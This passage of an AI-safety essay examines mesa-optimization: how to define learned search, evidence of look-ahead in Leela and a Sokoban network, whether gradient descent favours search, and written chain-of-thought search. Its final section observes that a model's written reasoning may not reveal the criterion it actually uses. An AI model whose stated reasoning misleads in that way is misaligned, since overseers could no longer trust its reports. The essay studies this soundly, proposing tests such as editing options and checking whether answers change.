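The 2019 paper acknowledges that it has no precise definition of an optimizer, and NicholasKees and janus add that nobody quite knows what search is either. Most people would agree that A* and Monte Carlo tree search, which Leela's engine uses, are forms of search, but they disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent are.

Broader definitions of optimization cover too many systems. One, from Alex Flint, describes a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. This works well for an agent acting on its surroundings, but when applied to the inside of a network, it also seems to include image classifiers, which turn many different noisy pictures into one label, layer by layer. One forum writer later tried to define every kind of search, judged the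 result too broad to be useful, and proposed looking instead for separate steps, such as generating, scoring or discarding options. Checking the four conditions one at a time is a similar approach, and it has the same advantage that partial results are still informative.

On AXRP, Hubinger defended defining optimizers by their internal mechanism. Training favours some internal structures over others, he argued, so one cannot judge how likely it is to produce an optimizer without specifying what an optimizer looks like inside. He accepted that the definition leaves out many models, including some that might be dangerous.

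The host, Daniel Filan, challenged Hubinger with an imaginary program that has a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of a path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which actually finds the minimum. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it finds the longest. Hubinger replied that the real objective is the negative of the labelled one, and that a tool that revealed the labels but not the implementation would mislead its user. A probe is such a tool, because it can show that a network represents the length of a path but not whether the network selects for long or short paths.

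Even a good definition might not help researchers recognize search in an unfamiliar form. NicholasKees and janus compare networks with chess masters, who remember a group of pawns as one unit and so think about far fewer possibilities. The masters lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, in positions that would not arise in real games. A network that compressed its options in this way would not store them as moves or boards. The more it compressed them, the more its activations would look like noise to anyone who did not know the encoding.

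A network might also search over constraints instead of solutions. Someone planning a long trip may know they need a flight before deciding much else, and a chess player may look first for threats that any good plan has to answer. Researchers who looked only for complete candidate plans would miss this kind of search. NicholasKees and janus note that an experiment often tests something narrower than its hypothesis. For example, an experiment meant to test whether a network proposes candidates may test only whether it proposes them in a format that a linear probe can read. A negative result would then count only against the narrower claim.

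The Sokoban research shows that this warning was sensible, but also that the problem can sometimes be solved. Probing for a separate value for each plan had failed because the network stores the plan and its score in the same numbers. A close study of the weights solved the problem, but few networks are small enough to study this way.

Jenner, who led the 2024 study of the chess network Leela, found it surprisingly easy to get good evidence of look-ahead without understanding the algorithm, and the project made little progress on the algorithm. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but had only anecdotal evidence for this. Jenner considers the results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. The safety case for studying learned search mostly depends on the search being general and having a compact objective that researchers could read or replace.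 Whatever Leela does is probably specific to chess, and Jenner thinks it unlikely that the network contains a search that researchers could redirect to a new goal.

That judgement seems right about Leela, but it concerns only one kind of benefit. NicholasKees and janus argue that a search which can take on many problems must receive its target as an input, because a target built into the procedure could not be changed. The small path-finding networks meet this requirement better than Leela does because their goal is a token in the prompt, although that goal can only be a node in a graph. Their example suggests that researchers may be able to find and replace a network's target if training required the network to accept different targets.

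### Whether gradient descent favours search

The compression argument for learned optimizers rests on the assumption that training favors short programs. Its critics reply that short programs are often slow. For example, a program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it is almost useless. Gradient descent optimizes the weights for performance within a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of memory. A network that uses layers to compare candidates has fewer left for better heuristics, so there is no general reason to expect search.

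The 2019 paper already contained parts of this objection. Hubinger and colleagues thought that evolution might favour optimizers more than deep learning does, because a genome has to describe a brain indirectly and in far less space, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, though Hubinger later proposed a counterexample.

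Transformers are also at a disadvantage because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, information in a forward pass only moves upwards and a layer cannot pass anything back to itself. If a search needs the same subroutine five times in a row, a transformer has to learn it separately in five places, while a recurrent network has to learn it only once. The findings match this fairly well. The Sokoban network reuses one set of plan-extension kernels at every tick, while the path-finding transformers had to learn path extension separately in each layer.

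One of the two main replies to the critics is that they define "search" too narrowly. They mean a process that evaluates many candidates, whereas those who expect search often mean any general method of solving problems, which can be efficient. Someone solving a hard problem spends most of the time on subproblems and analogies and tries very few complete solutions. These techniques work on many problems, so a network that had to solve many of them could reuse the same machinery. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker, because solving least squares by a direct formula would also count as search, even though it considers no candidates.

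The other reply is that some problems have no shortcuts, so heuristics do not work on them and search is at no disadvantage. The critics mostly accept this and give random mazes as an example. The experiments support it too, since transformers learned to look far ahead in graphs only after researchers removed the easy cases and the shortcuts, and language models write rhymes with little sign of a plan when late retrieval is good enough. Whether gradient descent favours search therefore depends on the data.

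Whether a network learns search also depends on whether gradient descent can find it, which Hubinger and colleagues called reachability. Training improves a network in small steps, so an algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place may never appear, even if it would perform well. In the path-finding experiments, a small language model learned much longer look-ahead when the distances in its training problems increased gradually than when it was trained on all distances at once. The network had the capacity for the algorithm in both cases, and the order of the training problems determined whether training found it. Failing to find search in one network is therefore weak evidence that the same design could not learn it.

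### Search written out in words

A language model can also search in its output. If asked to list ten options, rate them and choose the best, it will write out each step. Models trained to reason at length do something similar without such detailed instructions. Whether this meets the original definition depends on whether the output is considered part of the system.

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer searches internally, so whether a written search qualifies depends on what counts as the system. If the system is a single forward pass, the text is outside it, and a written search is no evidence about what happens inside. If the system is the model together with everything it has written so far, the search is internal. The second boundary seems more natural for a system that acts on its own conclusions. Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save and recall information to favour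 mesa-optimization, and used a recurrent network as a simple example. Text that a model writes and rereads does the same job as a recurrent state, and also removes the limit set by the number of layers.

Whether the search is learned depends on who supplied the procedure. A user who tells the model to list options, rate them and choose one has designed the search, much as TreeQN's designers did. If training rewarded only correct answers and the model came to write out alternatives and compare them, the search is learned and meets the definition about as well as anything in the table.

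Written search is also far more general than the searches researchers have found in activations. The same model can compare holiday plans, proofs or chess moves, depending on the prompt. Filan asked on AXRP whether a person who plans to play a game of Go, and then plans moves within the game, has a second optimizer inside the first. Hubinger thought the person probably has one set of machinery that optimizes for different things at different times. A model that reasons in writing fits that description, so its search is closer to the general-purpose search that NicholasKees and janus consider most concerning.

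A researcher can't determine the objective just by reading the text. When a model writes that the third option is best, it produces that judgement in forward passes, and the criterion it uses there may differ from the one it wrote down. The words can mislead in the same way as the variable names in Filan's program. The remaining conditions are easier to test in text than in activations. A researcher can delete an option, swap two scores or reverse a verdict, let the model continue, and see whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, the model reached its answer by some means other than the written search.
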